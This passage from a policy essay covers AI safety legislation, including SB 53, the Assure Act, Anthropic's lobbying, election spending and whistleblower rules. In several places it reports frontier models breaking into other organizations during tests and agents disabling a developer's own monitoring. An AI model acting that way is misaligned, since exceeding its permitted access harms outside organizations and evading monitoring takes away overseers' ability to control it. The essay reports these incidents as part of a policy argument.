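| Assembly analysis, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Warnings, and troubling behavior in tests |
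| SB 53's findings, September 2025 | None | |
| Executive Order N-9-26, September 2026 | None | |
| Assure Act web page, December 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |

Members of Congress also became more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

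These are still proposals. By early December the break-ins had contributed to an order, a set of recommendations and several bills, but the legislature hadn't yet amended SB 53 to cover them.

### Whether the break-ins caused the change

Few of the ideas were new. SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown requirement, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a broader definition of reportable incidents. The arguments for these provisions had been available all along, so something else must have changed Newsom's mind.

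The break-ins are an obvious possible reason for Newsom's order, but the timing makes the link less clear. In a September 9 article, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, a state office was still defending SB 53's narrow reporting rules. Newsom issued the order nine days later.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. Dario Amodei then called for a slowdown in AI development the same month, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea the week before Newsom's order. A governor can propose strict rules much more easily when the head of a leading developer has just said that the industry should slow down.

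Politics may also have influenced him. Kuang calls Newsom a likely presidential contender in 2028, and AI gave him an issue on which to attack President Trump. He also had public support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Support that broad probably didn't depend on one company's conduct, though a single poll can't show how much opinion had changed since July.

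The content of the proposals helps somewhat to separate these causes. The wider definition of an incident and the agencies' recommendations on containment respond directly to the break-ins. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement has little to do with Hugging Face and fits better with the broader fear that AI development was getting out of control. Independent verification was coming anyway, because Newsom had already signed two bills on it that September, both of which legislators had introduced in 2025.

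Most likely, the break-ins made general warnings more believable, and the resignation and Amodei's statement then turned concern into political pressure. If so, a named failure helped achieve something that general argument hadn't. Campaigners didn't have to choose OpenAI as a target to get this result, because OpenAI and Hugging Face made the incident public, and journalists and officials did much of the remaining work.

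### When the best example comes from a careful developer

Campaigners who want to show that voluntary promises fail have a stronger example in Anthropic than in xAI, which is uncomfortable because Anthropic has the highest safety grade in the index. xAI released a model that broke the company's own limit on dishonesty, but a skeptic can answer that xAI is careless and that better companies keep their word. The skeptic can't say that about Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause.

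Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a legislator considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, only careless companies break their promises under competitive pressure. Under the second, nearly all companies do. A laggard has a 90 percent chance of breaking a promise under either theory, while a careful developer has a 10 percent chance under the first and a 90 percent chance under the second. Learning that a laggard has broken a promise doesn't change the odds, because that was equally likely under both theories. If the legislator instead learns that a careful developer has broken one, the probability of the second theory rises from 50 to 90 percent.

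So the argument for binding rules is most convincing when it cites the lapses of Anthropic, the company critics may have most reason to spare. This is hard on Anthropic, which could lose customers and recruits to laggards that made no such promise.

Campaigners can reduce the harm by blaming competition, as Gallagher did when writing about Anthropic's dropped promise. The example then serves more as evidence of competitive pressure than as an accusation against Anthropic. But many people will remember only that Anthropic broke a promise, whatever reason the campaigner gave.

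The break-ins raise the same difficulty. Bauer-Kahan's web page names OpenAI, which announced its role, but not Google, which kept quiet until the press found out. She had good reason to choose the best-known case, but her choice adds to the penalty developers face for being candid.

### The subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project

People who name a large company can also face legal demands from it. In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had cosponsored the bill. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, and that Calvin said the company had demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

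Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Elon Musk was funding him, he would have replied that he wished it were true.

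OpenAI said the reason was its lawsuit with Musk, who was challenging the company's plan to change its nonprofit structure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had supported Musk in the case and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but it denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI hadn't responded since.

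Kwon's account explains why OpenAI asked about Musk and money, but it doesn't explain as well why the company would need Calvin's messages about a state bill. Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Both groups had criticized OpenAI's restructuring, so their experience doesn't establish whether campaigning for SB 53 alone would have brought a subpoena. But working on a law for every developer doesn't protect a group that has also criticized one of them. A three-person nonprofit that has to hire lawyers and search its files has much less time for legislators, while the expense is trivial for OpenAI. Encode kept working on legislation despite the subpoenas and now cosponsors the Assure Act.

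Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before describing the subpoena in detail, because he didn't want the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". He had a sympathetic story about a powerful company, but thought telling it would do the bill more harm than good. His decision suggests that campaigners can't assume attacking a company helps. An attack may distract legislators from the bill or make the bill look like part of a feud.

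### The Chevrolet Corvair

The best-known American example of winning an industry-wide rule by citing one company's failure comes from the car industry. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of neglecting safety. In the first chapter, he argued that early Chevrolet Corvairs, made by General Motors, were likely to go out of control in a sharp turn because of their rear suspension. Most of the book dealt with problems across the industry, such as what happens to people inside a car when it crashes. In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law requiring the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars.

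A general law passed even though Nader had singled out the Corvair, and the car gave a technical subject a memorable beginning. But GM's response may have mattered more. The company hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized to him at a Senate hearing. The scandal made Nader famous and led many people to buy his book.

OpenAI's subpoenas resemble the GM case only a little. OpenAI used an open legal procedure and publicly defended its reasons, whereas GM's detectives worked in secret. Calvin also told his story too late to help SB 53.

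Nader had much stronger industry-wide evidence than AI campaigners do. Nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, in cars of every make. Congress could have justified the law by citing those deaths, without hearing about the Corvair. Nobody can cite a comparable number of deaths from frontier models, so campaigners for AI laws have to rely more on warnings and near misses, and a vivid case helps them more.

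The Corvair also shows how a named example can be unfair. GM had redesigned the suspension before Nader's book came out, and a government study published in 1972 found that early Corvairs handled at least as well as some comparable cars and weren't abnormally likely to go out of control. A driver who replaced a Corvair with a Volkswagen Beetle would have got the same general type of rear suspension. GM suffered for a fault it shared with others, but the law was still a good one because it covered every carmaker and didn't depend on the Corvair being the worst car on the road.

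The most serious problem with the comparison is where the evidence came from. Nader learned about the Corvair from lawsuits by injured drivers. GM had not volunteered the information, so campaigners who attacked the company had little candor to discourage. But much of what people know about AI developers' failures comes from the developers themselves. A campaign built on those failures could lead developers to disclose less, leaving less evidence for the next campaign.

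### Whether campaigners can leave names out

Campaigners didn't need to cite a developer's failure to get SB 53 passed, and there is little sign that they needed to in New York or Illinois. Citing one probably helps in passing stricter rules. The proposals of late 2026 show that politicians act much faster when they have a real case to point to, even if the case isn't their only reason for acting.

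A campaigner who would rather not name a developer can often leave that to others. Newsom named none in his order, but he had little need to, because the press had been writing about OpenAI for two months. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) names two companies in its headline, even though the recommendations would apply to every developer. Leaving names out of a speech or a bill may keep the campaigner on better terms with a company, but it won't do much to protect that company's reputation.

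Supporters of the Assure Act could also name companies without being selective. Instead of citing only OpenAI, they could say that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organizations during tests. This is a better argument for a common rule, since four cases at four companies suggest a problem with the whole industry. Naming all four would also deny Google the advantage it gained by staying silent. The list would still leave out any developer that has kept its break-ins secret, so supporters who use it should say so, and can add that this is one reason to require reports.

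## Whether careful developers shape the rules to their advantage

Developers as well as campaigners lobbied over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI opposed it, though it would bind them both. The argument that common rules let critics avoid choosing between developers assumes that no developer shapes those rules to its own advantage. If a careful developer does, critics who back its preferred law to stay neutral are unknowingly favoring that developer.

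People who accuse a developer of regulatory capture may mean that it makes the rules so costly that smaller rivals can't afford to comply, or so weak that it can carry on much as before. These charges are nearly opposites, so evidence against one may support the other. A developer can also gain from a law without doing anything wrong. In the invented race between two developers, the purpose of a good law is to stop the reckless developer from undercutting the careful one, so the careful one does better under it.

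### How companies gain from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will hire lobbyists and follow every amendment, while members of the public, who each lose a few dollars, mostly won't notice. Stigler thought industries used this advantage to keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for their products and promote goods that people buy along with those products. Butter producers, for example, want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

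Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a large developer and several small companies compete to sell the same AI service at $10 a unit. A new rule adds $3 a unit to the small companies' costs but only $1 to the large developer's, because the large developer spreads the expense over more sales. If the small companies pass on their costs, the price rises to $13. The large developer then pays $1 more and receives $3 more on each unit, so it gains unless the higher price drives away too many customers. But if the law exempts the small companies, the price stays at $10 and the large developer earns $1 less on each unit.

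Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win respectable support. Baptists in the American South backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. Critics of Anthropic suspect it of being both Baptist and bootlegger. An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from a law meant to prevent one, so proving that the executive is sincere wouldn't show that the law is good.

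The two charges lead to different predictions about what a developer will ask for:

| Subject | A developer that wants costly rules will | A developer that wants weak rules will |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small companies | Oppose them | Accept them, or cite small companies as a reason to weaken the whole bill |
| Audits and licenses with high fixed costs | Support them | Oppose them, or ask to choose its own auditor |
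| Duties beyond its current practice | Support those it can meet more cheaply than its rivals | Oppose them |
| Enforcement before any harm occurs | Support it | Oppose it, or ask for a high burden of proof |

### Anthropic and the state bills

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's lawmakers that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wanted the attorney general to be able to sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It also opposed creating a new state agency with power over safety standards and requiring developers to write safety plans that the state could judge inadequate. Lawmakers granted most of its requests in full or in part. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it never formally supported the bill.

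Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes this as public opposition to SB 1047 followed by an endorsement of the "far weaker" SB 53. "Opposition" is a little strong, since Anthropic ended up mildly favorable to SB 1047, but its amendments did weaken that bill, and they closely match the second column of predictions.

Anthropic argued in its defense that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its staff had spent months writing their own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company's later trouble with inconclusive tests suggests that this worry was sincere. The uncertainty is a good reason not to let a state agency dictate the tests, but a much weaker reason to make the attorney general wait for a disaster before acting, since a city can close a restaurant with a filthy kitchen before any customers fall ill.

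Critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against a part of SB 1047 that would have made cloud companies check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule would have affected Anthropic very little, but it would have affected Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main investors and sells it computing power. The critics are guessing that Anthropic acted to help Amazon, though the guess has some basis.

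SB 53 was closer to what Anthropic wanted. Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and had supported it to protect startups. A company trying to raise small rivals' costs would have opposed the exemption. It covers even a startup like Safe Superintelligence, which might one day compete directly with Anthropic.

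SB 53 also doesn't cost the companies it covers very much, so the charge of costly rules fails against it. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the company's size, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic at its rate of revenue in late 2026. The relative difference is large, but 1 percent of revenue won't drive anyone out of business, and a company with $400 million in revenue avoids nearly all of that cost.

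The same facts make the charge of weak rules more plausible. Large developers can comply with SB 53 easily, partly because they were already doing most of what it requires. Modeling a law on the companies' own safety frameworks also makes it easier for legislators to argue over details and never consider an outside standard. Still, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so California might have ended up with a weak law whatever Anthropic preferred. We can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its endorsement, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both support a law that required so little of them.

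In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act, writing that it could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill then covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so he could hardly have meant ordinary startups. A company that wanted to burden startups would have kept quiet about this supposed danger, but Clark used it to argue for softening a law that would bind Anthropic.

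The allegations about Europe are harder to judge. Critics say that Anthropic's representatives privately opposed making safety frameworks compulsory, using the same arguments as OpenAI's representatives, and that people close to the company worried that it planned to help weaken the Code of Practice. These claims rest on unnamed sources. Anthropic's signing of the whole Code in 2025 doesn't refute them, because a company can try to weaken a document and then sign it. The European Commission publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, but they show only that a meeting took place and roughly what it was about.

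Anthropic has asked for more since then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, it said that transparency was no longer enough. A month later Anthropic (2026) called for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. It has also split from its competitors over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, and its other statements suggest that it is presumably the one in favor. A company that only wanted weak rules wouldn't have needed to do any of this, since Congress wasn't about to impose stricter ones against its wishes.

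### David Sacks's accusation

The best-known accusation against Anthropic came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

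A week later Amodei replied that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups, that they are among its most important customers, and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". In Stigler's terms, most startups are complements to Anthropic, because they buy access to Claude and build products on it. Amodei's reply is a good answer for those startups. It doesn't cover the handful that train competing models, which are substitutes, but the revenue exemption in SB 53 protects most of them.

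Sacks also gave Anthropic too much credit for the state laws. Scott Wiener had been writing AI bills in California before Anthropic endorsed one, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act despite Clark's complaints. Sacks was defending an interest of his own, too, since venture capitalists own shares in the companies he was worried about. That doesn't make him wrong, but he gave the same reason for distrusting Anthropic.

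He would have had a better case against Anthropic's views on trade. The company wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against developers that copy American models by distillation. These measures would raise costs for DeepSeek and Moonshot but not for Anthropic, as Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict. Anthropic cites national security, and Amodei says the company has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic may be motivated by both security and competitive advantage. But export controls are separate from the frontier AI laws, so even if Anthropic backed the controls purely to hurt its competitors, that would not make SB 53 a worse law.

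### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a dangerous model only in narrow cases. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined much as in SB 53. No other agency could have suspended a model.

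According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would not have had to defer to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have had to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

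The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, so long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Because the draft would have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models, and would have overridden the main state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

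The draft fits the charge of weak rules very closely, because it would have put a heavy burden of proof on the government and let developers choose their own auditors. It also fell well short of Anthropic's public position from June, that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that congressional offices had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that some members of Congress wouldn't support any AI law unless it limited regulation somewhere, so a realistic proposal had to address their concerns. He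 also promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he admitted was "not precise enough".

Cimino also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it. Anthropic has some reason to worry. Mowshowitz rejects most of the statement but agrees that abuse is a real danger, and says the government's ad hoc action against Anthropic's Fable 5 did lasting damage. But Mowshowitz's solution is better than Anthropic's. The government could block a model first, under a formal procedure, and the developer could then challenge the order quickly in court. This would guard against abuse without leaving a dangerous model available during the court case.

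In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said he hadn't read the text and the team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do. If so, he probably didn't set out to weaken the law, but that isn't very reassuring, because it means a company's commercial interests can end up in a bill without its chief executive deciding they should.

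### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In an open letter to Newsom, it argued that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but that "early-stage teams often cannot". The bill already exempted small developers from its main duties, so OpenAI, like Clark in New York, was using small companies to argue against rules aimed mostly at large ones.

On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major developer had yet asked for changes to the law.

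Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like these could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because newer companies would have to pay for more staff, technology and internal reviews. OpenAI had already done much of this work after the hack, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in that position has an obvious reason to want its competitors to face the same expense.

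Kimura's objection depends on whom the law covers. Under SB 53 as it stands, most of the cost would fall on companies such as Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can afford it. Kimura was thinking of a later law that applied to more companies. The Assure Act would cover some startups with little revenue, but only those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI. A company with that budget can pay for someone to watch its models during tests, and exempting it because it is new would be dangerous. Kimura himself thought the rules might both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary.

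Part of OpenAI's request also fits the charge of weak rules. Constantin notes that the request defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. It apparently leaves out cases where agents disable a developer's own monitoring without involving another organization, even though OpenAI disclosed that kind of problem in October.

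The hack can't fully explain OpenAI's change of mind, because OpenAI had already proposed federal rules before it happened. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed that proposal, which included evaluations for severe risks and a stronger government center for testing models. The review objected that the proposal listed duties that actually had to be carried out in sequence, and that OpenAI hadn't spelled out the early steps. A developer takes little risk in supporting strict evaluations if the government must first build an institution to carry them out, which could take years.

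### Election spending for and against regulation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have helped fund a campaign against AI regulation through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). When the network launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million for politicians friendly to the industry. By February 2026 it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), which describes the network's aims as rapid AI development and lighter regulation.

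Brockman, OpenAI's president, donates in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that this puts some distance between the company and one of the largest donors on the industry's side. Legislators in Sacramento can reasonably ask whether OpenAI's real view is that of the company, which wants a stronger SB 53, or that of its president, who pays to elect people opposed to laws like it.

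Anthropic has funded the other side. It gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic says the group can't use either gift to influence an election, but a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the associated super PACs, and Anthropic's employees can contribute up to $5,000 a year each to AnthroPAC, a separate committee that gives to candidates of both parties, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains.

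*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. So Amodei helped fund a network that defended Bores a year after Amodei's own co-founder had attacked the RAISE Act, which doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture.

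Meta has funded its own groups, mainly to help state candidates who favor light regulation. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), a public tracker, counted $1.6 million spent by Meta's groups up to March 6, 2026, compared with $11.3 million by Leading the Future and $3.0 million by Public First. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act were good for large developers, Meta and investors in large developers should have welcomed them. But Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, was one of the main donors on the other side. The spending by Meta and these investors is further evidence against the charge of costly rules. It also supports the charge of weak rules, but against Meta and the investors rather than Anthropic.

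The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats all of this as one effort by a small group of companies and donors, who had given more than $180 million before the midterms. That misses how directly the two sides were fighting each other, but the center is right that their fight doesn't cancel out the effect on everyone else. Legislators who consider sponsoring an AI bill now know that one faction of the industry may spend millions to defeat them, and that their most likely source of help is another faction, whose wishes they would be unwise to ignore.

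Voters may make this money less useful. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, after people turned against data centers and began to fear for their jobs. Candidates may now have to explain donations from AI companies.

### Staff who move between developers and policy bodies

Companies can also gain influence by hiring the people who help governments write the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 addresses questions that matter a great deal to developers, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. In their author notes, Ziosi and colleagues record where some of the report's 18 writers and advisers went afterward.

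Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53, became Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report who has defended the law's lack of detailed instructions, joined OpenAI. Michael Chen instead joined a government agency, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports.

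None of this shows that anyone slanted the report. According to the notes, Cuéllar and Ball did their work before they moved, and the report recommends more outside checking than SB 53 requires. But a researcher who may want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to be tactful about Anthropic now, and nobody else can see what they choose to leave out. Once hired, the researcher also knows which officials to call and how they think.

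Governments would lose a lot if they tried to stop all movement of people between government and AI companies. Few people understand both frontier models and legislation, and Chen's new office would struggle to judge an incident report without some of them. Amodei says that every major AI company has hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations, and that Anthropic chooses people for their competence. Anthropic no doubt does, but competence also makes former insiders more effective lobbyists.

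### When expertise becomes undue influence

Legislators need to hear from developers. In 2024, for example, only Anthropic could have told them how its safety policy had worked in practice. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) sets a demanding test for calling such help capture. An accuser should say what policy the public interest called for, show that the actual policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

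By that test, nobody has proved that Anthropic captured SB 53. The case for capture is stronger with SB 1047, because the company asked for specific amendments and got most of them. But people still disagree about whether the original bill would have been better for the public, and Newsom vetoed the amended one. The draft federal bill was at most an attempt at capture, because no member of Congress had introduced it.

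Critics can object before capture is proven. They can ask whether a developer is supplying facts or deciding for the public how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove it. In its draft, Anthropic settled both questions in the developers' favor. Critics can also ask whether officials can check what a company tells them, and whether the company says the same things in private as in public. Anthropic failed on the last point in October, when its confidential draft turned out to be weaker than its published framework.

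The existing safeguards don't help much with these questions. California and the federal government require companies that lobby to report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not what changes they asked for. California bars many former officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year, but the rule doesn't apply to researchers at think tanks. Super PACs must name their donors, but many of the nonprofits that give to them don't have to name their own. Transformer has called on the groups that favor AI safety to disclose their donors voluntarily.

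Groups may not follow even the existing rules. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. The center wants stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. Ending unlimited spending would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, so AI legislation will probably be settled long before then.

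### Backing a bill while criticizing its supporters

Good laws sometimes end up with bad clauses because their supporters don't look closely at their allies. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. The scrubber rule took away most of the reason to switch. Environmental groups could have supported the law while opposing that clause.

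A weak proposal from Anthropic can do more harm than an equally weak one from Meta, so critics of AI developers have particular reason to read Anthropic's closely. Legislators may dismiss Meta's objection that a bill is too strict as the usual complaint, but they are more likely to believe the same objection from Anthropic because it has the highest safety grade. A cautious legislator may then treat Anthropic's position as the most that anyone could reasonably ask for.

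Anthropic is also more likely to listen. Stanciuc reports that by October 20, four days after Politico published the draft, Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite part of it. Calvin, whose organization had worked on the same side as Anthropic to pass SB 53, was among the draft's loudest critics, and he didn't have to give up that alliance to criticize it.

Someone leaked a detailed proposal that Anthropic had written, but the public has seen no comparable draft from Google or xAI. If critics respond only to the drafts they happen to see, companies will learn not to put their requests in writing. Critics could ask every large developer to publish the amendments it has requested to bills such as the Assure Act, and legislators could make publication a condition of meeting with developers.

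The usual objection to criticizing a careful developer, that it helps less careful rivals, has less force when the criticism is about lobbying. A campaign over Anthropic's conduct may slow Anthropic down and let xAI catch up, but a successful campaign over its lobbying produces a stricter law that binds xAI too. Critics still have to choose which company's proposals to read most closely, but they can choose the careful developer's without giving its rivals an advantage.

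## Outside monitoring once the laws are in force

Once a law is in force, critics could leave its enforcement to the state if developers obey it without public pressure on particular companies. The evidence from SB 53's first year is mixed. All five American-owned developers in the index published or updated a safety framework as the legal deadlines approached, which anyone can check on their websites. It is much harder to tell whether they followed these frameworks. Most of the public accusations have come from the Midas Project, a small independent watchdog that checks companies' conduct against their promises or the law and publishes its findings, and most have been against OpenAI.

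### What outsiders can do in California

Anyone can compare a developer's framework and transparency reports with its conduct, without permission or a lawyer. But this works only for promises that can be checked from public information. A reader can see whether a system card contains a risk assessment, but not whether the company encrypted an unreleased model's weights or limited who could access them.

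Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An outsider will rarely know that last detail and may not know which developer to name. Someone who reported the Hugging Face break-in on the day Hugging Face announced it could not have named OpenAI, which didn't come forward until five days later.

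SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The law doesn't require the office to tell people what it decided about their reports.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Anyone can write to ask for an investigation, but the law sets no procedure for requests, no deadline for an answer and no way to appeal if the attorney general does nothing. A critic who is sure a company has broken the law can therefore do little more than publish the evidence and hope officials read it.

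### Complaints and alerts in Europe

Article 89 of the EU's AI Act gives "downstream providers", businesses that build AI systems on a general-purpose model, a formal right to complain to the European Commission's AI Office about the model's provider. The complaint must set out the facts and the rules the business thinks the provider has broken. These businesses know the models well, but they also depend on them, so they have a commercial reason to avoid a dispute with their supplier.

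A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model.

Civil society groups have neither of these rights. Article 85 lets any person or organization complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the act, but only the Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, so a national authority could do little with a complaint about such a model. A group can still write to the AI Office informally, give evidence to members of the panel, or persuade a business to complain about a model it uses. The group could perhaps also build a simple product on the model and complain as a downstream provider, since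 the act sets no minimum size for downstream providers, though officials might not take this seriously.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see much of what outsiders can't. If a developer skipped a promised safeguard, someone on its safety team would probably know, and SB 53 protects that person if they report the violation to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Few people could otherwise afford a long case against a company as rich as OpenAI.

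However, the law protects only employees who work on these risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly says that amendments removed contractors from the protections. Developers often rely on contractors for dangerous tests. The testing company Irregular was involved in the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models broke into other organizations. SB 53's whistleblower section would not have protected an Irregular employee who noticed a break-in and told the state.

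Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for a law that puts a heavy burden of proof on the company. But a dismissed employee sues after losing the job, and someone who expects to lose valuable shares and a career in a small industry may say nothing.

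European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers current and former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel for people who work with model providers.

A company's culture can undo these protections. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish and publicize a whistleblowing policy.

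Even a successful whistleblower may not help outside critics much, because reports to California are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, without names, so critics will learn that somebody complained but not which company the complaint was about.

### The February accusation against OpenAI

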